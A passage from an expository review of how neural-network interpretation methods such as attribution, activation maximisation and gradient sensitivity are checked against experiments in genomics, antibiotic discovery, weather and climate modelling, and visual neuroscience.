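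The benefit to Nanog also rose and fell with distance, and the attribution scores around Nanog motifs showed the same rhythm, with a period of 10.5 ± 0.3 letters. The DNA double helix makes a full turn every 10 to 11 letters, so motifs separated by a multiple of that distance face the same side. Nanog may bind better at these spacings because it can touch a partner protein on that side. Or it may bind to DNA wrapped around nucleosomes, the protein spools that package DNA, and reach only the side facing outward.

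The network was given no information about the helix. Five networks trained on different subsets of the data all showed the pattern, so it is not an accident of one training run. It also appears in the distances between motifs in the mouse genome and in the original binding measurements. *MEPP* (2022), a statistical method that looks for correlations between a motif's position and binding strength, later used another kind of binding data and found a period of about 10 letters for Sox2 motifs around Nanog motifs. As with the knots, a simpler method could recover the relation once a network had drawn attention to it.

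### What the gene edits tested

Avsec and colleagues then chose one region of the mouse genome that contained a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they changed two letters in one motif or the other, and grew three independent cell lines for each edit. BPNet had predictions for both edits:

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif destroyed | Lost at the motif | Almost gone near the edit, and weaker at the Nanog motif |
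| Nanog motif destroyed | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, and weaker in the area around it |

The measurements matched the predictions, including the asymmetry between Sox2 and Nanog. This is good evidence that the dependence exists in cells as well as in the network. From the binding data alone, an analyst could not have ruled out a third factor that attracts both proteins.

The test provides less evidence about the spacing, because both edits destroyed a motif and neither changed the distance between the two. A direct test would insert about five letters between the motifs, turning one to the opposite side of the helix, and then another five to turn it back. If the periodic rule is right, binding should fall after the first insertion and recover after the second. The rule is therefore supported by several consistent patterns in the data, while the claim that Sox2 helps Nanog is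 also supported by an experiment, though in a single region.

The motifs an attribution can find also depend on what the network learned to predict. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) used BPNet to model protein binding and a related network, ChromBPNet, to model accessibility (how open the DNA is to proteins). The accessibility model recovered the expected motifs for Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and Zic3 but missed Nanog's, which the binding model found. A motif may be missing only because it has little effect on the quantity measured.

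Biologists have also made use of this limitation by training separate networks on different cells. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) trained one BPNet model on normal human immune cells and another on cells that lacked the protein MORC3. The researchers inserted between 1 and 35 copies of a motif into background DNA and compared the predictions. The model of normal cells predicted that large clusters of the motif would be less accessible, whereas the model of cells without MORC3 did not. The comparison suggests that MORC3 closes off such clusters, a hypothesis that other experiments can check.

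### Enhancers designed from random DNA

Activation maximisation on images follows the gradient in small steps, but DNA has no small steps. Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023), in *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, used in silico mutagenesis to climb instead. They started with 500 random letters, tried all 1,500 single changes, kept the one that most increased the network's score for a chosen cell type, and repeated the process:

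$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x' \in N(x_t)} f_c(x').$$

$N(x_t)$ is the set of sequences that differ from $x_t$ by one letter, and $f_c$ is the score for cell type $c$.

They did this for 6,000 random sequences, with Kenyon cells, neurons in the fruit fly's brain, as the target. After 15 changes, the typical score for Kenyon cells had risen from almost 0 to almost 1, while the scores for other cell types stayed low. The team found that this simple search compared well with more elaborate ones for the computing time it needed.

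Random DNA contains by chance some binding sites for repressors, proteins that keep a gene switched off. The search tended to destroy these sites first and then built sites for activators, mainly the proteins Eyeless, Mef2 and Onecut. Some of the best early changes did both at once.

A laboratory can make these sequences, unlike most prototypes. The team put 13 of them into the fly genome, each next to a gene for a fluorescent protein, and 10 lit up the Kenyon cells specifically. The other three fly lines also lacked a protein that normally marks Kenyon cells, so the cells themselves may have been missing. The team also evolved the same random sequences towards a type of glia, the supporting cells of the brain, and four of six worked. Similar methods produced working enhancers for human cells.

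A working enhancer confirms the network's prediction for that sequence, but it doesn't show that biologists have correctly explained why it works. Taskiran and colleagues separately tested one part of the explanation, the role of repressor sites. In six active enhancers, they changed letters between the activator sites to create repressor sites, leaving the activator sites intact. All six stopped working. The researchers had chosen changes that the network predicted would reduce activity, so the experiment also tested the network. Still, the result is hard to explain if the repressor sites have no function.

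The success rate depends heavily on the target. de Almeida, Schaub and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted design of synthetic enhancers for selected tissues in the Drosophila embryo*, designed enhancers for five tissues of the fly embryo. They did not climb towards a peak. They generated random sequences and selected some that scored highly, eight for each tissue. Of the 40 enhancers, 31 were active somewhere and 27 were active in the intended tissue:

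| Tissue | Active in the intended tissue |
|---|---|
| Central nervous system | 8 of 8 |
| Muscle | 8 of 8 |
| Epidermis | 7 of 8 |
| Gut | 2 of 8 |
| Brain | 2 of 8 |

Tests on known enhancers had led the team to expect roughly these low figures, so such tests can give scientists some warning before they pay for an experiment. The low figure for the gut may have arisen because the network had learned a motif that matters there but not what makes an enhancer specific to the gut. It relied on motifs for GATA proteins, which the fly uses in the gut and in several other tissues, and some of the failed gut enhancers were active in those other tissues.

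Chen, Loubiere and colleagues (2025) later reported, in *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo*, a strategy for designing tissue-specific enhancers that work reliably in mice. As in the fly work, they first trained networks on DNA accessibility across the genome, then adjusted them with a smaller set of known enhancers. The published version, *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* (2026), describes designing enhancers with a program called Ledidi and then testing them in mouse embryos.

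### AlphaGenome and the limits of longer sequences

Enhancers can lie hundreds of thousands of letters from the gene they control, far outside BPNet's 1,000-letter window. AlphaGenome, a network from Google DeepMind, reads a million letters at once and predicts thousands of measurements from them, including gene activity, accessibility and protein binding. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) compared it with the best available models on 26 tests of predicting the effects of genetic variants. It equalled or beat them on 25.

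One example is a mutation found in a form of leukaemia, which inserts extra letters about 7,500 letters from *TAL1*, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active. In silico mutagenesis of the normal sequence predicted that no single change within 40 letters of the site would affect the gene. In the mutated sequence, it highlighted a new binding site for the protein MYB, a site that biologists had already identified in 2014. It also highlighted a nearby motif that resembles the binding sites of the ETS family of proteins, but nobody yet knows what that motif does. The method therefore recovered a known mechanism and suggested a new hypothesis, that the ETS-like motif also affects *TAL1*, which researchers could test by editing those letters.

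AlphaGenome becomes less accurate as the distance between a variant and its gene grows, and it underestimates the influence of very distant enhancers. Its input is long enough to contain nearly all of them, since 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed pairs of enhancer and gene lie within a million letters of each other. The model therefore receives the relevant letters but gives them too little weight. An attribution map will repeat this mistake, so a biologist planning a laboratory test should treat a low score for a distant enhancer as weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

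AlphaGenome is also better at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity than at predicting by how much. Avsec and colleagues compared predicted and observed effects for 17,675 variants associated with gene activity in people. The rank correlation was 0.50 when they counted increases as positive and decreases as negative, but only 0.10 when they ignored direction and compared sizes. For the variants with the strongest predicted effects, the signed correlation rose to 0.73. A biologist choosing variants to test would therefore do better to rely on the strongest predictions, and on their direction more than their exact size.

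Another problem is predicting from people's own DNA which of them have a more active version of a gene. Avsec and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome on personal genomes, and they call this task a known weakness of models of its kind. One likely reason is that such models learn from a reference genome, which contains one version of each region, so they learn how different regions behave but not how the same region behaves in different people. This matters for attribution because in silico mutagenesis uses the model to predict the effect of changing a letter in a given region, and the training data contain few direct examples of such changes.

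### A search for the part of a molecule that matters

An analyst can replace the letters of DNA one by one because they come in a fixed order, which the atoms of a drug molecule lack. Chemists also care less about single atoms than about substructures, which are groups of connected atoms that many molecules can share. Molecules built around the same substructure form a structural class, and new classes of antibiotic are especially valuable because bacteria are less likely to resist them already. New antibiotics of any kind are scarce. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* (2026) counts only 29 authorised since 2010.

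In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 39,312 compounds for their ability to stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections, and for toxicity to three types of human cell. They trained graph networks on the results, treating atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links, and used the networks to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.

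At that point they had a ranking. To explain it, they searched each promising molecule for a rationale, a connected substructure $S$ of the molecule $M$ that keeps the predicted activity high on its own:

$$S \subseteq M, \qquad f(S) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. The search removes atoms and bonds from the molecule piece by piece and asks the network to score what remains. There are too many orders of removal to try them all, so a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on those that have kept the score high so far.

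In an invented example, a molecule consists of a ring, a side group and a long chain, and scores 0.90. Without the chain it scores 0.85, without the side group 0.40 and without the ring 0.05. With a threshold of 0.80, the rationale is the ring together with the side group. In silico mutagenesis identifies letters whose replacement would change the prediction, whereas this search identifies a part that is sufficient to reach the threshold. The two methods can give different results. If a molecule had two separate active parts, removing either would make little difference, but the search could return each of them as a rationale.

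The method has a weakness similar to that of uncorrected gradients on DNA. A fragment cut out of a molecule may be unlike any compound in the training data, which can make the network's score for it unreliable. The laboratory tests therefore used complete compounds containing the substructures.

### From substructures to mice

Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds against *S. aureus*. The active compounds belonged disproportionately to the classes the rationales had suggested. One class worked against MRSA, a strain of *S. aureus* that resists many common antibiotics, and against enterococci that resist vancomycin, often a drug of last resort. Bacteria were slow to develop resistance to it. In mice, it reduced the number of MRSA bacteria in skin and thigh infections.

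The team could have found the same molecules from a ranked list, because the network had already given them high scores. The explanation added the general claim that compounds containing this substructure should kill the bacteria. Chemists can test this claim on molecules that were never on the list. They can also compare the substructure with existing antibiotics to see whether it is new, and they know which part to keep when they alter the rest of the molecule to make a better drug.

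It is harder to judge how much the rationales improved the choice of compounds. The excess of active compounds in the predicted classes is encouraging, but compounds with a clear rationale may also have had higher scores. The cleanest test would compare compounds with equal scores, some with a shared rationale and some without.

The rationales also did not reveal how the drugs work. In Jensen's terms, they identified a dependence between structure and activity but not the mechanism behind it, because the networks learned only from whether compounds stopped bacterial growth and harmed human cells. Biologists needed further experiments to find the mechanism. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes strong evidence that the molecules disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane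 that supplies the cell with energy. They do this without much damage to the membranes of human cells.

The team passed its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit co-founded by James Collins, who heads the laboratory. Phare Bio planned to study the compounds' chemical properties and possible clinical use, while Collins's laboratory began to design more candidates from the same findings. Success in mice is an early step. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, around 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail before human trials or in the first phase of them, because they prove toxic or don't work well enough.

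## Weather and climate models, where the right sensitivities are partly known

Laboratory tests on DNA and antibiotics can check only a few of a network's predictions at a time. Weather researchers can check more broadly because they know the physics of the atmosphere well enough to forecast with it. For decades they have differentiated the equations to find out how a forecast depends on its starting state. A neural weather model can be differentiated too, so researchers can compare its map of these sensitivities with the one from the physics. The physical map is imperfect because physical models only approximate processes such as cloud formation, but it does not depend on the network.

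### Working backwards through a forecast

A weather model, physical or neural, takes the state of the atmosphere at one time, computes the state a short time later, and repeats. To study a forecast, researchers choose one number $J$ from the final state, such as the strength of the wind over a bay. They then ask how $J$ would change if the starting state $x_0$ changed slightly. For a forecast of $N$ steps, the chain rule gives

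$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = A_1^\top A_2^\top \cdots A_N^\top\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_N},$$

where the matrix $A_k$ contains the slopes of step $k$. The calculation runs from right to left, from the forecast time back to the start. A program that does this for a physical model is called an adjoint model. Backpropagation does the same for a network.

Suppose three towns lie in a row from west to east and the wind blows from the west. Every hour, each town's temperature becomes the average of its own temperature and that of its western neighbour. Let $J$ be the temperature in the eastern town after two hours. The slope of $J$ with respect to the temperatures one hour earlier is ½ for both the eastern and middle towns. With respect to the starting temperatures, it is ¼ for the eastern town, ½ for the middle one and ¼ for the western one. The two-hour forecast is therefore most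 sensitive to the starting temperature in the middle town, which is upwind of the target.

Adjoint models are hard to write, especially for clouds and rain, and they need a lot of computing. According to Eos, a science magazine, they can measure sensitivities only up to about five days ahead. Backpropagation doesn't need a simplified linear version of the model, so Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, hope that networks can measure sensitivities further ahead. The gradient is still a slope at one starting state and describes only small changes, so researchers have to recompute it as they go to follow larger ones.

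### Cyclone Xynthia

In February 2010, cyclone Xynthia hit western Europe and killed more than 50 people. Two members of Baño-Medina's team, James Doyle and Carolyn Reynolds, had helped to compute the sensitivities of the storm's forecast to its starting state for a 2014 study, using the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based weather model. The team computed them again with SFNO, a neural network that predicts 73 variables around the globe six hours ahead. They ran SFNO six times in a row to get a 36-hour forecast, then calculated how the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on the starting state.

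The maps looked very similar. In both, the winds depended strongly on a narrow filament of moist air inside an atmospheric river, a long band of water vapour that stretched from the Azores towards Iberia. A sharper contrast between the filament and the drier air beside it led to stronger winds. Both maps also showed an S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to north–south wind west of Portugal. When the team lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the network's sensitivities moved west, against the prevailing wind, as in the example of the three towns.

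The team then changed the starting state in the direction of the gradient, by amounts no larger than typical measurement errors. The kinetic energy over the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and reversing the change lowered it by about as much. The same changes had almost no effect when the team moved them 20 degrees west, to an area where the map showed little sensitivity.

But the network's map was coarser than the COAMPS adjoint's, with lower peaks. According to the network's map, more humidity high in the atmosphere would strengthen the winds near the surface, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. The network also depended much more on geopotential, which measures the height of a pressure surface, than on any other variable. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables, so its adjoint has no geopotential map to compare.

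Correlated inputs may explain the dependence on geopotential. The height of a pressure surface depends on the temperature of the air below it, so a network can get much of the same information from either variable. A low score for temperature would then reflect which of the two inputs the network relies on, rather than the physics of the storm. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same dependence on geopotential in two typhoons.

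They call their comparison purely qualitative. The two models started from different data and had different variables and grids, so nobody can tell how much of any mismatch comes from the network's errors. The storm was also in the network's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples. The similar maps are good evidence that the network had learned some real relationships, but this evidence covers only one network and, in detail, one storm.

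An adjoint also can't check claims about a network's internal units, which have no counterpart in the physical model. Researchers have to compare these with weather records instead. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) relates features inside GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network, to the position, intensity and pressure structure of cyclones.

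### Accurate forecasts with the wrong slopes

It might seem that a network with accurate forecasts must have roughly the right sensitivities. A simple function shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the true rule is $g(x)$ and the network has learned

$$f(x) = g(x) + 0.01\,\sin(1000x).$$

The network's prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 10. The slope error is largest where the sine is zero, which is where the prediction is exactly right.

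Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

A small network trained to predict the three variables a short time ahead explained 99.99% of their variance on test data. Because the equations are known, the correct sensitivities can be computed without the network. The network's sensitivities were sometimes furthest from the correct ones in the states where it forecast best.

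Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, removed the mismatches that had weakened the Xynthia comparison. They simulated a two-dimensional fluid heated from below, trained four networks on the same simulations, and compared the networks' gradients with the adjoint of the simulation itself. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. For the sensitivities, $J$ was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead:

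| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Similarity to the adjoint map | Relative error of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | almost 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | almost 2 |

The similarity is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The relative error is the size of the difference between the maps divided by the size of the adjoint map, so a blank map would have an error of 1. Three of the four networks had a larger error than a blank map, although their patterns were partly right. The Swin Transformer had the second-best forecasts but broke a smooth band of sensitivity into scattered patches of opposite sign.

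Chen and colleagues also changed the starting states by definite amounts and ran both the networks and the simulation. Each network responded much as its own gradient predicted, but differently from the simulated fluid. The sensitivity analysis had therefore described the networks correctly, and the networks had learned incorrect physics. Few other fields can distinguish an error in the analysis from an error in the network this clearly, because they have no independent sensitivity map to compare with.

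### Correcting the start of the 2021 heatwave forecast

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest reached 49.6 °C and broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6 degrees, according to *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024). Forecasts that started ten days before the peak missed its severity. The error could come from the models or from the starting state, which forecasters estimate from incomplete measurements.

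Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, used GraphCast to search for a better starting state. The search resembles activation maximisation, which changes an input to raise a unit's response, except that it changes the input to lower the forecast error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The researchers measured the error against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with model forecasts. The search requires data on the weather that followed, so nobody could have used it to predict the heatwave. It can show only whether there was a starting state from which GraphCast would have predicted the heatwave.

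Vonich and Hakim found such a state, and it reduced the ten-day error by more than 90% over the Pacific Northwest and by about 85% globally. When they gave the same state to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design, its forecast improved by a similar amount. This suggested that they had corrected a mistake in the estimate of the atmosphere rather than compensating for one in GraphCast.

Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, disagreed. They ran eight AI weather models from the corrected state and from another state that had worked well in a physical model, and forecast accuracy varied widely. They also ran 1,000 forecasts with one model, NeuralGCM, and found that many different starting states led to an accurate forecast. They suggest that the corrected state may cancel out the model's errors instead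 of being closer to the truth.

Suppose, for example, that a city warms by 5 degrees in ten days, but the model predicts only 3 degrees of warming and starts from a temperature that is 1 degree too low. Its forecast is then 3 degrees too low. The search raises the starting temperature by 3 degrees, which makes the forecast perfect but leaves the starting temperature 2 degrees too high, a larger error than before. A model without the warming error would forecast worse from this new starting temperature than from the original one, but a model with the same error would forecast perfectly. A second model can therefore reveal only the errors it doesn't share with the first.

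### Repairing the start or repairing the model

One heatwave is too little evidence, so in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025; figures from the June 2026 revision), Vonich and Hakim repeated the search for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. GraphCast's ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Pangu-Weather gained much less this time. Its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two time points that the search corrects. Vonich and Hakim nevertheless concluded that the corrections repair a mixture of errors in the starting state and errors in GraphCast.

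The corrections contain evidence of both. Averaged over the year, they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so this part of the correction may well be real. But adding the average correction to every starting state reduces the error by only 1–2%, so most of the improvement comes from changes specific to each date. A map of how much the corrections vary also shows a faint web that matches GraphCast's internal grid, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere.

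In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state unchanged and instead adjusted GraphCast's weights for each of 36 dates. Changing about 90,000 weights, 0.25% of the model's total, reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as correcting the starting state did. When they allowed both kinds of correction and varied how much each contributed, the error reduction over ten days stayed between 74% and about 80%. Forecast accuracy therefore can't show which correction is right.

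They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The search could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, it could change only GraphCast's weights. Without this rule, the corrected starting states reduced the error by 79% in GraphCast and 14% in Pangu-Weather. With the rule, they reduced it by 31% and 21%. When GraphCast also used the new weights, its error fell by 75%, nearly as much as without the rule.

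The new starting states seem more believable because they help Pangu-Weather more while relying less on GraphCast's peculiarities. They may still contain errors that the two networks share, or errors in ERA5. The changes to the weights are harder to interpret. Without the matching starting state, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. A real correction of GraphCast's physics should work from any reasonable starting state, so these changes may partly fit the details of individual dates.

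Meteorologists have long thought that small errors grow so fast that detailed forecasts are impossible beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim proposed, based on their 732 searches, that large-scale weather is predictable for more than 30 days. In the later paper, they gave GraphCast a separate set of weight changes for each day of the forecast, and the error fell by 87%. They acknowledge that this much freedom makes overfitting more likely and raises doubts about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result. Their proposal remains a hypothesis about the atmosphere, and independent observations would test it better than more searches against ERA5.

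*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses the same kind of search to look for starting states that lead to more intense heat. This is closer to activation maximisation because the search aims for an extreme outcome. It has the same weakness, because the most extreme forecast may depend on an error in the model.

### Optimal inputs and relevance maps for El Niño

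Climate scientists study patterns over months and years, often with neural networks that take a map as input and output an answer directly. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, proposed training such networks mainly to interpret them. They tested two interpretation methods on El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world, and on its use in seasonal prediction. They chose a familiar phenomenon to check whether the methods found known patterns before anyone relied on them to find unknown ones.

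Their "backwards optimisation" is another name for activation maximisation. It returns an optimal input, such as the map that the network most strongly classifies as El Niño. The other method, layerwise relevance propagation, passes the output's value, called relevance, back through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 and the unit receives a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2.

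Toms and colleagues found relevance propagation particularly well suited to the geosciences. One reason to prefer it is that El Niño events differ, and it gives a map for each event, whereas an optimal input is a single map for the whole class. Researchers can then group or average the event maps.

Nobody has a trusted adjoint for predicting El Niño many months ahead. Chen and colleagues therefore used three indirect checks on the sensitivities of CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño with useful skill up to 20 months in advance. The sensitivities were consistent from one event to another, predicted the network's response to specific changes in the input, and agreed with the known precursors of El Niño. The check on the network's responses supports only a claim about the network, as the fluid experiment showed. The agreement with known precursors concerns the climate, but it can't confirm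 a previously unknown precursor.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Climate scientists have also built artificial problems in which they know the correct attribution in advance. Mamalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generate the output by adding up a separate function of each input:

$$y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_n(x_n).$$

The inputs don't interact, so input $i$ contributes $C_i(x_i)$. The researchers train a network on the artificial data, apply an attribution method and compare the method's scores with these contributions.

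An invented case with two inputs shows how the methods can differ even if the network has learned the function perfectly. Let $y = 2x_1 + x_2^2$, and suppose both inputs are sea temperatures in degrees above their long-term average. At (1, 3), the scores are:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 2 | 9 |
| Gradient | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 18 |
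| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 2) | 2 | 5 |

The gradient is correct as a slope but gives the wrong contribution for $x_2$. Mamalakis and colleagues also concluded from their tests that the gradient, and a smoothed version of it, may be suitable for estimating sensitivity, but that sensitivity differs from attribution.

The last two rows differ only in the baseline. A baseline of zero compares the temperatures with an average year. A baseline of 2 for the second sea compares them with a year when that sea was already 2 degrees warmer than usual, and the extra degree then adds 9 − 4 = 5. Both scores are correct for the comparison being made. Higgs and colleagues therefore computed separate physical references for sensitivity, for methods with a built-in baseline and for methods where the user chooses one. They argue that each method should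 be judged on the question it is used to answer, because there is no single true explanation that all methods approximate.

A later benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), uses artificial images containing different shapes to test whether attribution methods can distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. The network classified over 99% of the test images correctly. The paper treats high accuracy as a condition for a fair test, because any mismatch should then come mostly from the attribution method and not from a badly trained network.

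That assumption now looks too strong. The Lorenz network explained 99.99% of the variance, but some of its sensitivities were still wrong. Zhu and colleagues found particle and molecule networks that were up to 98% accurate without relying much on the decisive points. An attribution method can therefore score poorly because it correctly describes a network's mistakes. When the data come from a known formula, researchers can check for such mistakes by comparing the network's slopes with the formula's before they score any attribution method.

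## Visual neurons, where synthesised images were shown to the brain

For most of the visual brain, neuroscientists have no equations like those weather researchers use to check a network's sensitivities. But they can show an animal any picture and record how its neurons respond. If activation maximisation on a model of a neuron produces a picture, they can test whether the real neuron responds to it.

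Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, describe a circular problem that held this field back. To learn what a brain area responds to, researchers have to show the right image, but they can't choose that image until they know what the area responds to. So they tended to try simple patterns, such as stripes, or categories they already suspected, such as faces. A model that predicts the area's response to any image lets them search much more widely.

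### The closed loop

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, studied the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The method is a closed loop because the model's results go back to the brain that supplied the data.

On the first day, five awake mice each saw 5,000 photographs, for half a second apiece. A microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse, using a fluorescent signal that tracks neural activity. The mice also saw another 100 photographs ten times each. A neuron's response to the same picture varies between showings, which limits how accurate any model can be.

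The researchers trained a network overnight to predict the neurons' responses. It had three layers shared by all the neurons, and separate final weights for each neuron. It also accounted for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running, which affect the responses. It reached about 78% of the highest accuracy possible given the variation in the recordings.

They then chose 150 neurons in each mouse and ran activation maximisation on the modelled version of each one, starting from a random image:

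$$x_i^{+} = \arg\max_x f_i(x).$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the predicted response of neuron $i$ to image $x$. The result $x_i^{+}$, the neuron's prototype, is called its most exciting input.

Over the following days, they used three-dimensional scans of the tissue to find the same neurons again, and showed the mouse the new images. They first gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast, so that no image could produce a stronger response just by being more vivid. The chosen neurons had reliable responses that the models predicted reasonably well, so the results may not hold for neurons that are harder to predict.

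### Mouse neurons and the striped patch

Textbooks describe the preferred image of a V1 neuron as a Gabor, a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$g(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2 + y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda} + \phi\right).$$

The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch, $\lambda$ the spacing of the stripes and $\phi$ their position.

The standard models of V1 lead to this prediction. In the simplest, a neuron's response rises with a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the image. As with any linear model, the best image at a given contrast is a scaled copy of the weights, so a neuron with Gabor-shaped weights responds most to a Gabor. The energy model instead adds the squares of two weighted sums,

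$$r = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are Gabors whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Any mixture of the two is a best image, and every such mixture is again a Gabor.

The most exciting inputs looked different, with sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dotted textures and curved strokes. Searches that started from different random images produced much the same picture, so these shapes did not depend on the starting image.

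Walker and colleagues compared the synthesised images with four kinds of control image. One was the neuron's linear receptive field, the best image according to a model with the nonlinear steps removed. Another was the Gabor that the network predicted would excite the neuron most. For the other two, they used the network to search 5,000 new photographs for the best patch of the same size, position and contrast, and showed it both cut out and within the whole photograph.

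| Control image | Neurons | Stronger response to the most exciting input | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The first row combines all five mice, and the others come from one session with one mouse. For many single neurons the difference was too small to be certain, but across the population the most exciting inputs clearly produced stronger responses in every comparison. The network's predictions for these images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the recorded responses.

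To check whether the search had only found a better estimate of each neuron's weights $w$, the team used both kinds of image as linear filters to predict responses. The linear receptive field predicted them better, so the advantage of the most exciting inputs must come from the nonlinear part of the neuron's behaviour.

The patches of photographs that produced the strongest responses closely resembled the most exciting inputs, which suggests that mice often see such patterns. But in the model, only 1.6% of photographs produced more than half the response to the most exciting input, and only 0.04% produced more than three quarters.

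A model led to the hypothesis that many neurons in mouse V1 respond more to corners and textures than to any Gabor, and the hypothesis passed a test in the brain. People can state it without referring to the network. Walker and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a small brain may benefit from picking out useful features early, even if this makes its vision less general.

### Monkey neurons, with and without a model

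Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used synthesised images to control neurons in macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, an area further along the visual pathway than V1, where neurons respond to more complex shapes. Their network was trained differently from the mouse model. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the researchers trained such networks on more than a million photographs, each labelled with its most prominent object.

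They had two aims. The first was to push the firing of a single recording site above the highest rate it reached naturally, which the images did predictably. The second was to make one site in a group highly active while keeping the rest quiet, a harder test because the model has to be right about every site in the group. Bashivan and colleagues describe their control of whole groups as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

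In 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues searched for images that strongly activate a neuron, without fitting a model to it. Researchers can't run backpropagation through a living neuron, so their method, XDream, uses a genetic algorithm, which doesn't need gradients. A generator turns codes into images. The researchers show these to a monkey and record the neuron's response to each one. The algorithm keeps the codes that produced the strongest responses, mixes them and adds random changes, and the generator turns the new codes into the next set of images.

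This prevents a mistaken model from misdirecting the search. But every step takes recording time, and a noisy response can make a poor image look good. The search is also limited to images the generator can produce. With a fitted model, researchers can ask further questions after the recording has ended, such as how rotating the image slightly would change the predicted response. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated the method on units in artificial networks because a thorough evaluation would have required an impractical number of experiments on real neurons.

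### Least exciting inputs

Each of these searches looked only for a maximum. Suppose two neurons both fire 10 times a second while the animal looks at a grey screen, and 18 times when it sees a curve. Dots reduce the first neuron's rate to 4 but don't affect the second, while a grid does the opposite. Activation maximisation returns the curve for both neurons. To tell them apart, researchers also have to search for the image that produces the weakest response, the least exciting input:

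$$x_i^{-} = \arg\min_x f_i(x).$$

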